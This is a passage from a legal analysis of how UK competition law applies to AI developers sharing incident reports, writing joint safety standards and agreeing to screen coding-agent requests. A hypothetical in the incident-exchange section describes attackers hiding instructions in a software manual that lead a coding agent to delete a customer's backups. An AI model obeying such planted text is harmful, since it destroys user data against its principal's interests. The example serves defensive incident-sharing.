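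Incident-reporting laws mostly require companies to report to authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. In the UK, a company must normally tell the Information Commissioner within 72 hours about a breach of personal data that puts people at risk.

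None of these duties requires a developer to send its report to a rival. A company that has to tell an authority which customer an incident affected and how it plans to change its model cannot use that duty to justify sending the same document to competitors. Even if a foreign duty did require this, it would be a weak defence, because the exclusion in the Competition Act is for requirements under UK legislation. Developers should prepare a separate, shorter report to share with each other. If Parliament wanted them to share more than Chapter I allows, it would have to require this clearly and specify what information to share.

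### An incident exchange for five developers

If five developers that together have most of the UK market want to warn each other about attacks and failures, they can design an exchange that probably falls outside the Chapter I prohibition. However, the CMA has not approved any such scheme, and the legal outcome would depend on the details.

The companies start by writing down the purpose of the exchange, which is to stop an attack or failure at one company from harming people through another company's system. This purpose excludes comparing products, planning releases and deciding together how to respond. Each company remains free to ignore a warning, fix the problem in its own way or publish its own account.

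The developers then decide which data the purpose requires. They appoint an independent trustee to receive and check reports. The trustee is bound by confidentiality agreements with each developer.

| Data | Recipients | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Attack methods and technical signs of an attack | Security staff at every participating company | Within hours |
| Type and seriousness of a failure, and its general cause | Safety staff at every participating company, without the source's name | After the trustee's check, normally within two days |
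| Name of the reporting developer and version of the model | Trustee only | With the report |
| Number of incidents of each type | The public | Twice a year, with a seven-month delay |
| Customer names, prices, launch dates, training compute and planned products | Nobody, including the trustee | Never |

The urgent warnings cannot wait until they are historic, so keeping them lawful depends on leaving out commercial information. Statistics can be held back for seven months, the upper end of the rough estimate based on how often OpenAI releases models. The developers should extend this delay if figures older than seven months still guide their business decisions.

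The trustee has to do more than delete names. If only one of the five developers sells a voice assistant, a report about a voice assistant identifies that developer. The trustee could write "a consumer product" if the lesson does not depend on the voice feature. If the lesson does depend on it, the reporting developer should decide whether it is willing to be identified to the others, and the trustee should make sure the report reveals nothing else.

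A total can also reveal an individual company's figure. Suppose the five companies report 4, 7, 9, 12 and 68 incidents of one type, a total of 100. The company with 12 knows that the other four had 88. If it expects the three smallest figures to total about 20, it can estimate the largest almost exactly. The trustee could publish a range, such as 50 to 150, or combine this type with others whenever one company accounts for more than half of the total. The designers would have to choose these thresholds, since the Guidance does not set any.

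Inside each company, reports that contain more than a simple warning should go to a clean team, a small group that has strict duties of confidentiality and takes no part in commercial operations, such as setting prices or choosing launch dates. This is harder for AI developers than for a company that only needs to check a spreadsheet, because somebody has to change the model or its safeguards. The clean team could instruct the engineers to block a certain kind of file, for example, without forwarding the report.

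Any developer should be able to join on the same published terms, with fees that a start-up can afford. The exchange may require secure storage and a contact who can respond at night, provided that its founders must meet the same requirements. It should give reasons to any company it rejects and have someone who does not work for a competitor review the decision. It could also send urgent warnings to independent security companies and to developers that do not want to join, at the same time as members receive them, but without details that would help attackers.

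Most exchanges would take place in writing through the trustee. When a call is necessary, the trustee circulates an agenda beforehand, a competition lawyer attends and everyone receives minutes soon afterwards. The five should review the exchange every year and drop any field that has not helped to prevent harm.

Suppose one of the developers discovers that attackers hid instructions in a software manual that made its coding agent delete a customer's backups. It sends the trustee the hidden text, a description of the failure and a setting that stops it. The trustee passes these to the other four developers the same afternoon without naming the sender. On a call the next morning, an engineer reveals that the failure was at his company when he explains that the repair worked, and he begins to say that the company's next agent will now be a month late. The lawyer interrupts him, the other participants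 say they do not want to hear about launch plans, and the trustee records their objections in the minutes. If he had already given the new date, each company would also need to keep it from the staff who decide on launches, and take advice on whether to report the disclosure to the CMA.

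## Industry safety standards

When developers write a common safety standard, they decide together what counts as safe enough, which goes further than warning each other about attacks. The CMA calls this a standardisation agreement, meaning one whose main purpose is to define technical or quality requirements that products, services, production processes or methods may comply with. A list of tests for new models, rules for storing model weights securely and conditions for using a safety logo all fit this definition.

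Standards usually help competition. A common safety test lets a hospital compare AI assistants from three developers, which is hard if each developer measures safety in its own way. A start-up can also win trust faster by passing a well-known test than by asking customers to trust its own. But competitors can use a standard to keep a rival out or to avoid the cost of improving their products.

The Guidance does not cover technical standards that a body prepares when exercising public powers, and cites a 2009 EU judgment about Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, for this exclusion. If Parliament gave a regulator the power to set compulsory tests for AI models, those tests would not be a standardisation agreement.

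### How a standard can restrict competition

A standard can affect up to four markets. The table applies them to a standard on preventing the misuse of AI models.

| Market | What it would be here | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Products or services | AI models sold to businesses | Customers stop buying from developers that cannot comply |
| Technology | Licences for methods of detecting misuse | The standard requires one method, and the owners of other methods lose their customers |
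| Standard development | Organisations that write competing AI safety standards | Members promise to use only their own organisation's standard |
| Testing and certification | Laboratories that check whether models comply | Only one laboratory may issue certificates |

Some uses of a standard restrict competition by object. The CMA gives the example of a national manufacturers' association that sets a standard and presses outsiders not to sell products that fail it. Another example is established producers colluding to keep a new technology out of an existing standard. In an EU cartel case about insulated pipes, companies used standards to prevent or delay a technology that would have lowered prices. An association of AI developers would run a similar risk if it pressed cloud companies not to host any model that had failed its tests.

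Most safety standards do not aim to restrict competition, so their legality depends on their likely effects. A standard cannot have a restrictive effect without market power. Harm is also very unlikely where several voluntary standards compete effectively, or where a standard covers only a minor part of the product, such as the address where researchers report faults. A standard written by the five largest developers needs more care. Even then, high market shares do not prove harm, because a standard often becomes more useful as more of the industry adopts it.

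### The soft safe harbour

For standards that may create market power, the CMA describes a soft safe harbour with four conditions:

- Participation in developing the standard is unrestricted.
- The procedure for adopting it is transparent.
- Nobody has to comply with it.
- Everyone can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

An agreement that meets all four conditions of the safe harbour will normally fall outside the Chapter I prohibition, and the parties will not normally need to assess it further. The safe harbour is only guidance, so a court could still reach a different conclusion.

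If an agreement does not meet a condition, the CMA does not presume that it restricts competition. The developers have to assess its effects themselves and, if it restricts competition, check whether it meets the section 9 conditions. The CMA accepts that organisations develop standards in different ways and welcomes competition between those approaches. A closed group of developers can therefore write a lawful standard, but it has more to prove than an open group.

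### Whether a forum of frontier developers is open

Participation is unrestricted only if all competitors in the affected markets can take part, including in the preparatory work. The organisation must also use objective and non-discriminatory procedures to allocate votes. A forum that admits only frontier developers does not meet this condition if its standard also affects companies that sell smaller models. The forum could argue that frontier models are a separate market and that its standard applies only to them. This argument would be weak if customers often chose between frontier and smaller models, or if banks came to expect every supplier to follow the standard.

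Membership terms that look neutral can also exclude competitors. An annual fee of £500,000 would keep out many start-ups, as would a requirement to have trained a very large model. The CMA also warns against excluding companies that develop technology but do not make the final product, because their technology may be better. A start-up that sells only a tool for monitoring models would be one such company. It has an interest in any standard on monitoring, and the large developers may prefer a standard that suits their own tools.

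There are three situations in which restricted participation may still be harmless:

- Several standards and standards organisations compete with each other. A developer excluded from one can join or support another.
- The members could not have adopted the standard, or would have been unlikely to, if more companies had taken part.
- The restriction is temporary and lets the members make quick progress, and all competitors can take part at the major milestones.

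Frontier developers could rely on the third situation for an urgent standard. For example, four of them might spend three months drafting rules for agents that can make payments, publish the draft, and then invite every competitor to propose changes and vote on the final version. They would have a weaker case if they invited comments only after the main choices had become too expensive to change. The second situation is harder to establish, because it is not enough to show that a larger group would have been slower or more argumentative. However, if openness would have seriously delayed the standard, the members can raise that under section 9.

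Publishing the finished standard does not make up for a closed procedure. In *X/Open Group*, a group of computer companies with restricted membership developed common software standards. The European Commission found that this restricted competition even if the group published its standards, because outsiders could not influence them, did not gain the know-how that members acquired during the work and could not start using a standard before the group adopted it. The Commission nevertheless exempted the agreement, partly because the group was willing to release its results quickly. It also accepted that the group could not have worked if every willing company had a right to join.

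A forum can require technical competence as long as it applies the requirement fairly. The Guidance cites a case about ship classification societies, which inspect ships and set technical rules for them. The societies' association offered the European Commission new membership criteria that would admit any competent society that applied, but no others. By analogy, an AI forum could ask applicants to show that they can run dangerous-capability tests securely. It should publish the criteria and accept evidence from a small developer that hires an outside laboratory for the tests.

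Competitors and other interested parties must also be able to find out about planned, current and finished work in good time. A forum is not transparent if it announces a standard only on the day of adoption. A forum with good reason to limit its membership can reduce the harm by consulting outsiders on drafts and giving customers or consumer groups a representative. The wider the standard's likely use, the more important equal access to the process becomes.

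### Access and secret test questions

A company has effective access to a standard if it can obtain the specification for complying with it and any intellectual property rights it needs. Effective access is difficult to provide for AI tests because a developer can train its model on published questions, and a good score then proves little. Some questions are also dangerous to publish, such as those that test whether a model can help make a pathogen.

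The Guidance does not discuss secret tests. Developers could argue that the specification describes what the test measures and how a model passes, but does not include the questions. Learner drivers know which skills the examiner will check and how many faults they may make, but not the route. A published standard could likewise set out the risks it covers, sample questions, the scoring method and the pass mark, while an independent laboratory keeps the real questions secret.

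This argument fails if some competitors have seen the questions. If five developers wrote the test, they can prepare for it better than a sixth that has not seen it, so the six developers do not have access on equal terms. The laboratory should therefore write the questions itself or commission them from people who do not work for developers. It should also offer every developer the same testing dates, number of attempts and explanation of a failed result.

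Patents can also block access to a standard. If the standard requires a patented method of detecting misuse, the CMA expects the owner to promise in writing, before the standard is final, to license the patent to anyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise must be irrevocable and bind any company that later buys the patent. An owner that does not want to license a technology may withdraw it early, so the others can choose a different method. These principles also apply to other intellectual property that gives its owner control over a standard, which could include copyright in a set of test questions.

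Participants should disclose in good faith any patents that the standard may need. Otherwise, a developer could stay silent until the others had adopted its method and depended on it, and then demand payment. This is called a patent ambush. Disclosure is unnecessary if the organisation requires everyone to license their patents for free, which may be the simplest policy for a safety standard.

The organisation does not have to check whether each fee is fair, but a fee should reflect the value of the technology and not the fact that the standard requires it. If a developer could have charged £50,000 a year for its method when equally good alternatives were available, it should not be able to charge £1 million merely because the standard requires that method. The Supreme Court held in *Unwired Planet v Huawei* (2020) that UK courts may ban a company from using an essential patent if it refuses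 to pay a fair fee, and that a fair licence may have to cover the whole world.

### When a voluntary standard becomes binding

The safe harbour does not cover an agreement that requires anyone to follow the standard. In one of the CMA's examples, consumer electronics manufacturers with substantial market shares develop a new audiovisual standard. They are unlikely to break the law if the process is open and transparent, they remain free to make other new products, and they do not restrict competition in other ways. If they agree to make only products that meet the standard, they probably restrict competition by limiting variety and innovation, and in some circumstances the agreement can be a restriction by object.

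A standard described as voluntary can therefore still fail this condition if its signatories have promised each other to follow it. A developer that decides alone to follow a standard, and says so on its website, has made no promise to its rivals. But if ten developers sign a statement that each will apply the standard to every new model, they have probably made an agreement, even if there is no penalty for breaking it. The obligation is clearer if the signatories can expel a member that departs from the standard.

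Developers can get much of the benefit from a narrower promise. In an EU case about an early Philips video cassette system, manufacturers had agreed to make only equipment that followed Philips' standard. The European Commission thought cassettes and machines would have stayed compatible if the manufacturers had merely promised to follow the standard whenever they made that type of equipment. AI developers could likewise agree to use a safety logo only on models that meet the standard, while each remained free to sell models without it.

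Large customers may also make a standard hard to avoid, for instance if every major bank independently decides to buy only compliant models. Most of the industry may then follow the standard in practice, even though the developers have not agreed to comply. An outside developer without access to the standard could lose most of its potential customers, so open participation and fair access become much more important.

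A compulsory standard is also difficult to defend under section 9. The CMA considers that terms making a standard binding on an industry are in principle not indispensable.

### Safety standards that equally good products cannot meet

In one of the Guidance's examples, an organisation sets widely used safety standards that most competitors in an unnamed industry help to develop. Before it adopts a new standard, a newcomer develops a product that performs as well as the others, and the organisation's technical committee recognises this. But the new standard's specifications exclude the product for no objective reason. The CMA considers the agreement likely to restrict competition and unlikely to qualify for exemption, because it reduces innovation and variety without being more efficient than a neutral standard.

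An AI standard could exclude competitors if the developers who wrote it based it on their own models. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and developers can monitor that text for signs of deception. A rule that every model must produce readable reasoning would exclude a model that reasons in some other form, even if its developer could detect deception equally well by examining the model's internal workings. A neutral rule would state how much deception a developer must be able to detect in a test and let the developer choose the method.

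Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case. Their developers cannot see every request, close a criminal's account or recall a model that proves dangerous, so they could not meet a standard that required any of these. Developers who keep their weights private would have a commercial reason to support such a standard, since free models take customers from them.

However, the comparison with the newcomer's product holds only if the open-weight model is equally safe, and users can often remove a downloaded model's safeguards by training it further. If a model could give real help with a biological attack, there is an objective reason to require safeguards that users cannot remove, even if no open-weight developer can yet provide them. That requirement would be hard to justify for a small model that gives no more help than a search engine with dangerous tasks. A standard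 that sets stricter requirements only for models with dangerous capabilities is therefore easier to defend than one that excludes all open-weight models.

The laboratory could make this distinction by measuring what a skilled attacker achieves with each model after a fixed effort, say two weeks of work and £20,000 of computing power. The attacker could retrain the weights of an open-weight model, but would have only a customer's access to a private one. Both models would have to meet the same limit on the harm that the attacker could cause, and an open-weight developer could pass by removing dangerous knowledge before release.

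### Who may certify compliance

An agreement on who tests compliance with a standard goes beyond defining the standard and generally affects a separate market for testing. If developers choose one laboratory as the only certifier, other laboratories cannot compete on price, speed or test quality, and developers may have to pay whatever the chosen laboratory charges.

The CMA accepts that temporary exclusivity can be justified, for example to recover large start-up costs. A laboratory might need £6 million for secure computers and specialist staff before it can test its first model. If it expects to earn £2 million a year above its running costs, it would recover the money in three years, so ten years of exclusivity would be hard to justify. The laboratory's fee must be reasonable and proportionate to the cost of testing, and the agreement needs other safeguards to stop the laboratory abusing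 its position. Developers should also ask whether the laboratory would have opened without exclusivity.

A certification scheme can also restrict competition among suppliers. In a Dutch case, certified crane-hire companies could not subcontract work to companies that the scheme had not certified. The European Commission said such a ban might be harmless if the scheme was completely open, independent and transparent and accepted equivalent guarantees from other schemes. An AI standard might similarly require certified developers to store their weights only with certified companies. The standard should then accept storage companies that another competent body has approved under equally strict rules.

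### Agreements to do no better than the law requires

Competitors can also use common requirements to limit the quality of their products. Paragraphs 8.86 and 8.87 of the Guidance describe companies that meet to discuss stricter regulation. These companies would be limiting quality if they reached an understanding that none of them will exceed the legal requirements. The CMA objects that such an understanding reduces competition on product features and limits customers' choice. Carmakers have twice been fined for conduct of this kind.

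The first case concerned selective catalytic reduction, a technology that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about it. In July 2021 the European Commission found that between June 2009 and October 2014 they had agreed on the sizes of AdBlue tanks and the distances cars could travel between refills, and had reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue a car would use on average. According to the Commission, all three had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but avoided competing to do so.

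The Commission fined the carmakers €875,189,000 and classed their conduct as a restriction by object, specifically a limit on technical development. Volkswagen had to pay close to €500 million and BMW close to €375 million, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because this was the first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development.

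All three companies acknowledged their part in the cartel. BMW Group nevertheless stresses in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that its tanks were much larger than agreed. If so, the agreement may have had little effect on BMW's cars, but that is no defence to a restriction by object. The Commission also did not decide whether the cars met emission standards. Developers therefore could not defend a similar agreement by showing that all their models complied with AI safety law.

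The second case was British. In April 2025 the CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case* announced fines of £77,688,917 for ten car manufacturers and two trade associations over two agreements about old vehicles. About £61.9 million of this was for an agreement on advertising. By law, at least 85% of a car had to be recyclable. The manufacturers agreed not to advertise that their cars exceeded this minimum, even when they did. All except Renault also agreed not to tell customers what percentage of recycled material their cars contained. (The other agreement was a promise not to pay the companies that recycled customers' scrap cars.)

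The advertising agreement lasted from May 2002 to September 2017. The CMA's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025) describes how the members enforced it. After Nissan advertised its Leaf electric car as 99% recyclable, members confirmed at a meeting in September 2011 that they would declare only that they complied with the law. A year later, a Jaguar Land Rover employee complained that another manufacturer's brochure described a car as around 95% recyclable, and Volkswagen promised to correct it. An Opel employee wrote that "the only way to avoid competition, is to stick to the legal requirements".

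Some of the reasons were not obviously selfish. The Opel employee feared that competition would lead to exaggerated claims, until somebody reported that more than 100% of a car was recyclable. Ford's representative said that exceeding the recycling minimum made less sense than reducing environmental harm elsewhere. The Jaguar Land Rover employee had a more self-interested reason for keeping quiet about recycled material, which was to avoid giving legislators figures they could use to set new quotas. The CMA still found a restriction by object, and it made no finding on effects.

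Manufacturers could still build more recyclable cars under the agreement, but the CMA noted that customers could not fully compare the cars and that companies may invest less in an improvement they cannot advertise. Mercedes-Benz took part but paid no fine because it had reported the conduct. The CMA fined one of the two trade associations £114,000 for chairing the meetings and intervening when members broke the rules, and the other £46,800 for attending and helping to settle disputes. An AI industry forum could be liable for similar conduct. On the same day as the CMA's fines, the European Commission fined manufacturers and a trade association around €458 million in a parallel case, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission and CMA issue fines in end-of-life vehicles recycling cartel settlements*.

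### Which AI safety thresholds limit competition

The emissions case also gives some guidance on lawful cooperation. In European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter to the carmakers, the Commission's competition department listed joint work that it saw no reason to investigate further. The carmakers had standardised the opening through which drivers refill AdBlue, so that any bottle or pump would fit. They had also agreed minimum quality requirements for parts, which each company was free to exceed. The letter gives the department's view and is not a Commission decision, but it helps to distinguish agreements on minimum standards from agreements on maximum ones.

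| Common AI rule | Closest comparison | Likely assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use the same format for reporting a security fault | The AdBlue opening | Low risk, because the format does not affect how safe a model is |
| A recommended standard says models should block at least 95% of attacks in a common test, and developers may do better and advertise it | The minimum requirements for parts | Low risk if the standard also meets the other safe harbour conditions |
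| Developers say only that a model passed and do not publish its score | The recycling agreement | High risk, because customers cannot see which model is safer |
| Developers agree that two weeks of safety tests are enough and that nobody will test for longer | The AdBlue tank sizes | High risk, because they stop competing to test more thoroughly |
| No developer releases a model above a certain level of capability | An agreement to limit output | High risk, whatever the level |

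An agreed minimum standard may still be unlawful. If developers bind themselves to the 95% figure, they remove cheaper models with weaker safeguards from the market, and some customers may have good reasons to want those models. For example, a company that uses a model only to sort its own invoices may not need strong protection against requests about weapons. The agreement would raise the quality of the least safe models but limit variety.

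A minimum standard can also turn into a maximum. If the standard requires models to block 95% of attacks, a developer whose model blocks 99% may lawfully decide on its own to save money by aiming for 95%. The problem arises if developers tell each other while drafting the standard that none of them intends to go above 95%. They should discuss what the test measures and which failures are dangerous, but not their target scores.

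Developers may have an honest reason to dislike published scores. A model can do well on a test because its developer prepared for it, and a small difference between two scores may be due to chance. The carmakers responded to a similar worry about exaggerated claims by agreeing to stay silent. AI developers could instead agree on how to run the test and report the margin of error, and leave each company free to publish its result. If exact scores would help attackers, an independent laboratory could publish broad grades, as long as a safer model could still earn a better grade.

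### Three current instruments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best-known joint promise by AI developers. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the Seoul summit in May 2024 with 16 signatories, and more companies signed later. Each company promised to assess severe risks, define thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below them and publish a safety framework. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

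The commitments probably still fall within Chapter I despite the governments' involvement, because no law required the companies to make them. The signatories have arguably accepted an obligation, so the safe harbour may not apply. The competition risk is still low, mainly because each company sets its own thresholds and can publish a stricter framework than its rivals and advertise the difference. Each company also judges for itself when its promise to hold back a dangerous model applies. The signatories include developers of open-weight models, such as Meta and Mistral, so the text does not appear to favour one way of releasing models. The risk would rise if signatories met to agree on common thresholds and a common response when a model crossed one.

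The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports are closer to a standard. Since 2025 the Forum has published reports on putting safety frameworks into practice, including how to assess capabilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. The reports describe practices and options that members do not have to adopt, and anyone can read them for free. But only companies that develop frontier models can join the Forum, so other developers do not have an equal say in the text. The reports therefore probably do not meet the first safe harbour condition.

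That matters little while the reports are one source of advice among many, but it would matter much more if regulators, insurers or large customers began using them to judge whether a developer is responsible. Outsiders would then be in a similar position to the outsiders in the *X/Open Group* case, because members would have shaped the requirements and prepared for them before publication. The Forum could reduce this risk by publishing drafts, inviting start-ups and open-weight developers to comment, and explaining why it rejected their proposals.

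ETSI, a European standards organisation with members around the world, has published a standard on the security of AI systems. It began as a voluntary UK government code of practice. ETSI issued it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in 2025 and then developed it into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement and include training staff to recognise threats and protecting the system's data and models.

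This standard fits the safe harbour best. Companies of any size can apply to join ETSI. Its standards are free to download, and under its patent policy it asks owners of essential patents to promise licences on FRAND terms. The principles mostly describe required results and let developers choose the technology. Nobody has to comply unless a law or contract requires it. Developers could lose this protection if they also agreed among themselves, for example, to meet the standard's requirements but not to offer customers stronger security.

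## Justifying a restriction by its safety benefits

If a safety agreement restricts competition and no block exemption order covers it, the developers have to rely on section 9. For most safety agreements, the hardest of its four conditions to meet will be that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits, because many of the people AI safety protects are not the developers' customers.

Suppose four developers make 70% of UK sales of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on their own. Criminals have begun using these agents to break into computer networks. The four developers agree to screen every request for signs of an attack and not to sell a coding agent without this screening. Each may screen more strictly than the agreement requires and advertise that it does.

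Screening costs money and blocks some honest work, so customers pay more and lose the choice of a cheaper, unscreened agent. The promise therefore probably restricts competition. The Research Order and the Specialisation Order do not cover it, because the developers are not researching or producing anything together.

### What the developers have to prove

The leading authority on proof is the UK Supreme Court's *Sainsbury's Supermarkets Ltd v Visa Europe Services LLC and others* (2020). Retailers had sued Visa and Mastercard over the default fee that a shop's bank pays to the shopper's bank on each card payment. For most of the period, this fee made up about 90% of what shops paid their banks for card services, and shops could not negotiate it down. The Court held that the fee restricted competition between the shops' banks. Visa and Mastercard argued that the fee also had benefits because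 it gave shoppers' banks a reason to promote card use.

Visa and Mastercard had to prove these benefits on the balance of probabilities. They objected that the Court of Appeal had set a higher standard by requiring facts and data, but the UK Supreme Court upheld the requirement. It reasoned that weighing benefits against harm is an empirical exercise, so a court cannot weigh a benefit that companies cannot establish empirically. Economic theory was not enough without evidence about the market.

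The Court relied on European Commission guidelines that require companies to substantiate the nature of each benefit, its link to the agreement, its likelihood and size, and how and when it will arise. To establish the link in the card case, the companies had to show that the fee made banks do something they would not otherwise have done, and that this increased card use or made card payments more efficient.

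To justify the screening agreement, the four developers similarly have to show that at least one of them would have screened less without the promise, and that the extra screening prevents attacks. Internal budgets and earlier product plans could help show the first. To test the second, the developers could hire skilled testers to attempt the same break-ins with and without screening. They would also need to find out whether criminals moved to another company's agent.

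A disaster that has never happened leaves no such record. The developers probably do not have to prove that it is more likely than not to occur, because the benefit they claim is a lower risk. Sprinklers make a factory safer even in a year without a fire. But the developers would have to prove that the risk is real and that their agreement reduces it appreciably. This reading fits the guidelines, under which likelihood is one of the things to establish, though a court could be stricter.

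### Whether fewer attacks count as progress

To be exempt under section 9, an agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. The CMA calls these benefits efficiencies, but they are not limited to lower costs. It accepts that safety standards may raise product quality and help customers choose. It also recognises a benefit when online marketplaces share data about sellers of counterfeits, because this protects shoppers from buying fakes.

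An agent that is less likely to delete its user's files is a better product, so preventing such accidents easily fits the condition. Preventing misuse is harder to fit, because a criminal's agent refusing to help doesn't make an honest customer's agent work better. The CMA's *Draft Sustainability Guidance*, published for consultation in February 2023, supports a broad reading of the condition. Its examples of benefits include reducing harmful effects "that the market has failed to address" from making or using a product. The draft is about the environment, but it interprets the same condition in the Act, so on its reading fewer cyberattacks should also count as a benefit.

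Cost savings from joint safety work are harder to present as a benefit, because the CMA considers savings from research partners closing their own projects unlikely to help customers. The partners would have to show that working together will produce results sooner, or make results more likely, and that this outweighs the loss of separate efforts. Three developers who replaced their safety teams with one institute would need this evidence. They would have a better case if each contributed something the others lacked, such as one team's expertise in biology and another's access to large models.

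### Whether a milder agreement would work

The restriction must also be indispensable, which in practice means reasonably necessary. The CMA in principle rejects compulsory standards on this ground, which weakens the four developers' case. However, in its discussion of information exchange, the CMA accepts that a restriction may qualify if every realistic alternative would bring significantly less benefit or none.

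According to the CMA's draft, companies that promise not to operate outside a standard have to show what the promise achieves that a voluntary standard would not. The four developers could instead publish a voluntary screening standard and award a logo to agents that meet it. They could share technical signs of new attacks and let each company respond in its own way. They could also limit their promise to the most capable agents, or to requests that involve other people's networks.

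Developers' best argument for a joint restriction is that none of them wants to be the first to adopt it. The CMA's draft guidance describes manufacturers who could use a less polluting material but do not, because it would make their products significantly more expensive. An agreement to switch together may then be necessary. A developer that screens requests alone has a similar problem, since it pays for the screening and loses customers who are tired of having legitimate requests refused.

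If only one developer screens its agents for misuse, criminals can use another developer's, and there may be almost as many attacks as before. The benefit therefore depends on how many developers take part, which gives them a reason to act jointly that factories cutting pollution don't have. One factory's cuts make the air a little cleaner whatever the other factories do.

The same reasoning can count against the agreement. The four developers have 70% of sales, so criminals could turn to other developers or download models that nobody screens. If these alternatives are good enough, the agreement raises prices and prevents very little misuse. The developers would need to show that the alternatives are less capable or harder to use.

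An agreement is also harder to justify if customers already want the safer product. In its draft, the CMA takes the view that businesses should compete to meet that demand where enough customers are willing to pay. Banks, for example, have good reason to pay for an agent that does not leak their data, so developers would struggle to show that they need a joint promise to supply one.

Even a necessary restriction must go no further than its purpose requires. The four developers do not need to agree on what they charge for screening or how many agents they sell. The promise should lapse after a year or two unless new evidence supports it. If screening required a large investment, the CMA would take into account the time needed to recover it.

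### Whose benefits count

The CMA defines consumers as all direct and indirect users of the products covered by the agreement. A bank that uses a coding agent is a consumer, and the people who use the banking app the agent helped write arguably are too. A small shop that does not use coding agents directly or indirectly is not a consumer, even if criminals use one to attack it.

The UK Supreme Court relied on this distinction in the card case. Visa argued that a court should add together the benefits to shoppers and retailers. The Court disagreed, because the retailers suffered the restriction and were a substantially different group from the shoppers. The benefits to retailers alone had to compensate them fully for their loss. In the Court's view, competition law is not meant to let companies harm consumers in one market to benefit those in another.

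The European Commission took a more generous approach in 1999, when it exempted an agreement in which washing-machine makers with over 90% of European sales stopped making their least energy-efficient models. Buyers would recover the higher purchase price through lower electricity bills. The Commission added that the environmental benefits to society would have been enough even if buyers had saved nothing. The four developers could point out that they too are withdrawing a product that harms outsiders. However, the Commission did not need its remark about society to reach its decision, and the remark is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's ruling.

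The CMA's draft leaves two ways to count some of the wider benefits. The first is to count the share of a benefit to society that goes to the customers themselves. For example, a company that buys a coding agent could also be the victim of a cyberattack, so it gains when there are fewer attacks.

Developers can also try to justify a restriction by showing that their customers value protecting other people. In the CMA's example, furniture makers stop using wood from unsustainable sources and prices rise significantly. Buyers may think the higher price is worth paying because they do not want to contribute to deforestation, but the CMA would expect the furniture makers to provide evidence of this, such as a survey. Developers could similarly ask businesses how much more they would pay for an AI agent that criminals cannot easily use, though people often say they would pay more than they actually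 do.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose screening costs UK customers £30 million a year, including the value of the honest work it blocks. Without the agreement, there is a 5% chance each year that criminals will use the four developers' agents in an attack that costs people and businesses in the UK £4 billion. With the agreement, the chance is 3%. The expected harm falls by 2% of £4 billion, or £80 million a year. After the cost of screening, the country as a whole has an expected gain of £50 million a year.

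Under the Supreme Court's approach, only the customers' part of the £80 million can offset their £30 million cost. Let *C* be the yearly cost to customers, *L* the loss from an attack, *d* the fall in its yearly probability, and *s* the share of the loss that customers would bear. The agreement compensates the customers only if

*s* × *d* × *L* ≥ *C*.

If customers would bear 60% of the loss, their benefit is £48 million and the agreement passes. If they would bear 20%, their benefit is £16 million, which leaves them £14 million worse off, so the agreement fails even though the country still gains £50 million. The agreement passes only if customers would bear at least 37.5% of the loss.

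The result also depends on the estimate of the risk, as the next table shows.

| Yearly chance of an attack, without and with the agreement | Total benefit | Customers' benefit if they bear 60% of the loss | Customers' benefit if they bear 20% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 6% | £160 million | £96 million (enough) | £32 million (just enough) |
| 5% and 3% | £80 million | £48 million (enough) | £16 million (not enough) |
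| 1% and 0.5% | £20 million | £12 million (not enough) | £4 million (not enough) |

Suppose the developers' expert defends the estimate in the middle row and a customer's expert defends the one in the bottom row. The two estimates average to a fall of 1.25 percentage points, which would give customers who bear 60% of the loss a gain of £30 million, exactly enough to cover their cost. But a court might not average the estimates. If it found neither expert more convincing, the developers would have failed to prove the higher figure and would lose.

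In its draft, the CMA recommends repeating such calculations under different assumptions, and accepts that a precise answer is not always possible. Companies may not need figures at all if the harm to competition is small and the benefits are obviously large. Developers may therefore strengthen their case more by reducing what the restriction costs customers than by arguing about probabilities. If screening only the riskiest requests cost customers £3 million and was no less effective, even the smallest benefit in the table would be enough.

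A disaster that would affect everyone raises a different problem. If 60% of people in the UK used the developers' models, directly or indirectly, roughly 60% of the victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would be their customers. Showing that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit would then be much less of an obstacle, but it would be extremely hard to prove how much the restriction reduces the probability of a pandemic. Suppose the pandemic would cost the UK £1 trillion. Reducing its yearly probability by one in 10,000 is worth £100 million a year, while reducing it by one in a million is worth £1 million a year. It is difficult to see what empirical evidence a court could use to choose between these estimates.

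For ordinary misuse, too, facts that help satisfy the necessity condition can make the fair share condition harder to satisfy. If most victims are not customers, customers have little reason to pay for protection, so developers have a stronger case that they must act together. But customers also receive less of the benefit. An agreement is easiest to exempt if customers gain enough to cover their costs but would not buy the protection individually, for instance because it works only if all the main suppliers provide it.

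### Whether competition survives

An agreement also fails if it allows the parties to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The four developers can argue that competition would remain because rivals have 30% of sales. If the other leading developers joined, criminals would have fewer alternatives, but customers would also have fewer suppliers outside the agreement.

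Under the CMA's draft, an agreement that covers a whole market may still qualify for an exemption if the parties can compete on key features such as price or quality. Coding agents differ in price, speed and the difficulty of the tasks they can do, and the screening agreement leaves developers free to compete on all three. The developers would weaken their case if they owned the only effective screening method and refused to license it to newcomers, especially if screening became an industry-wide standard.

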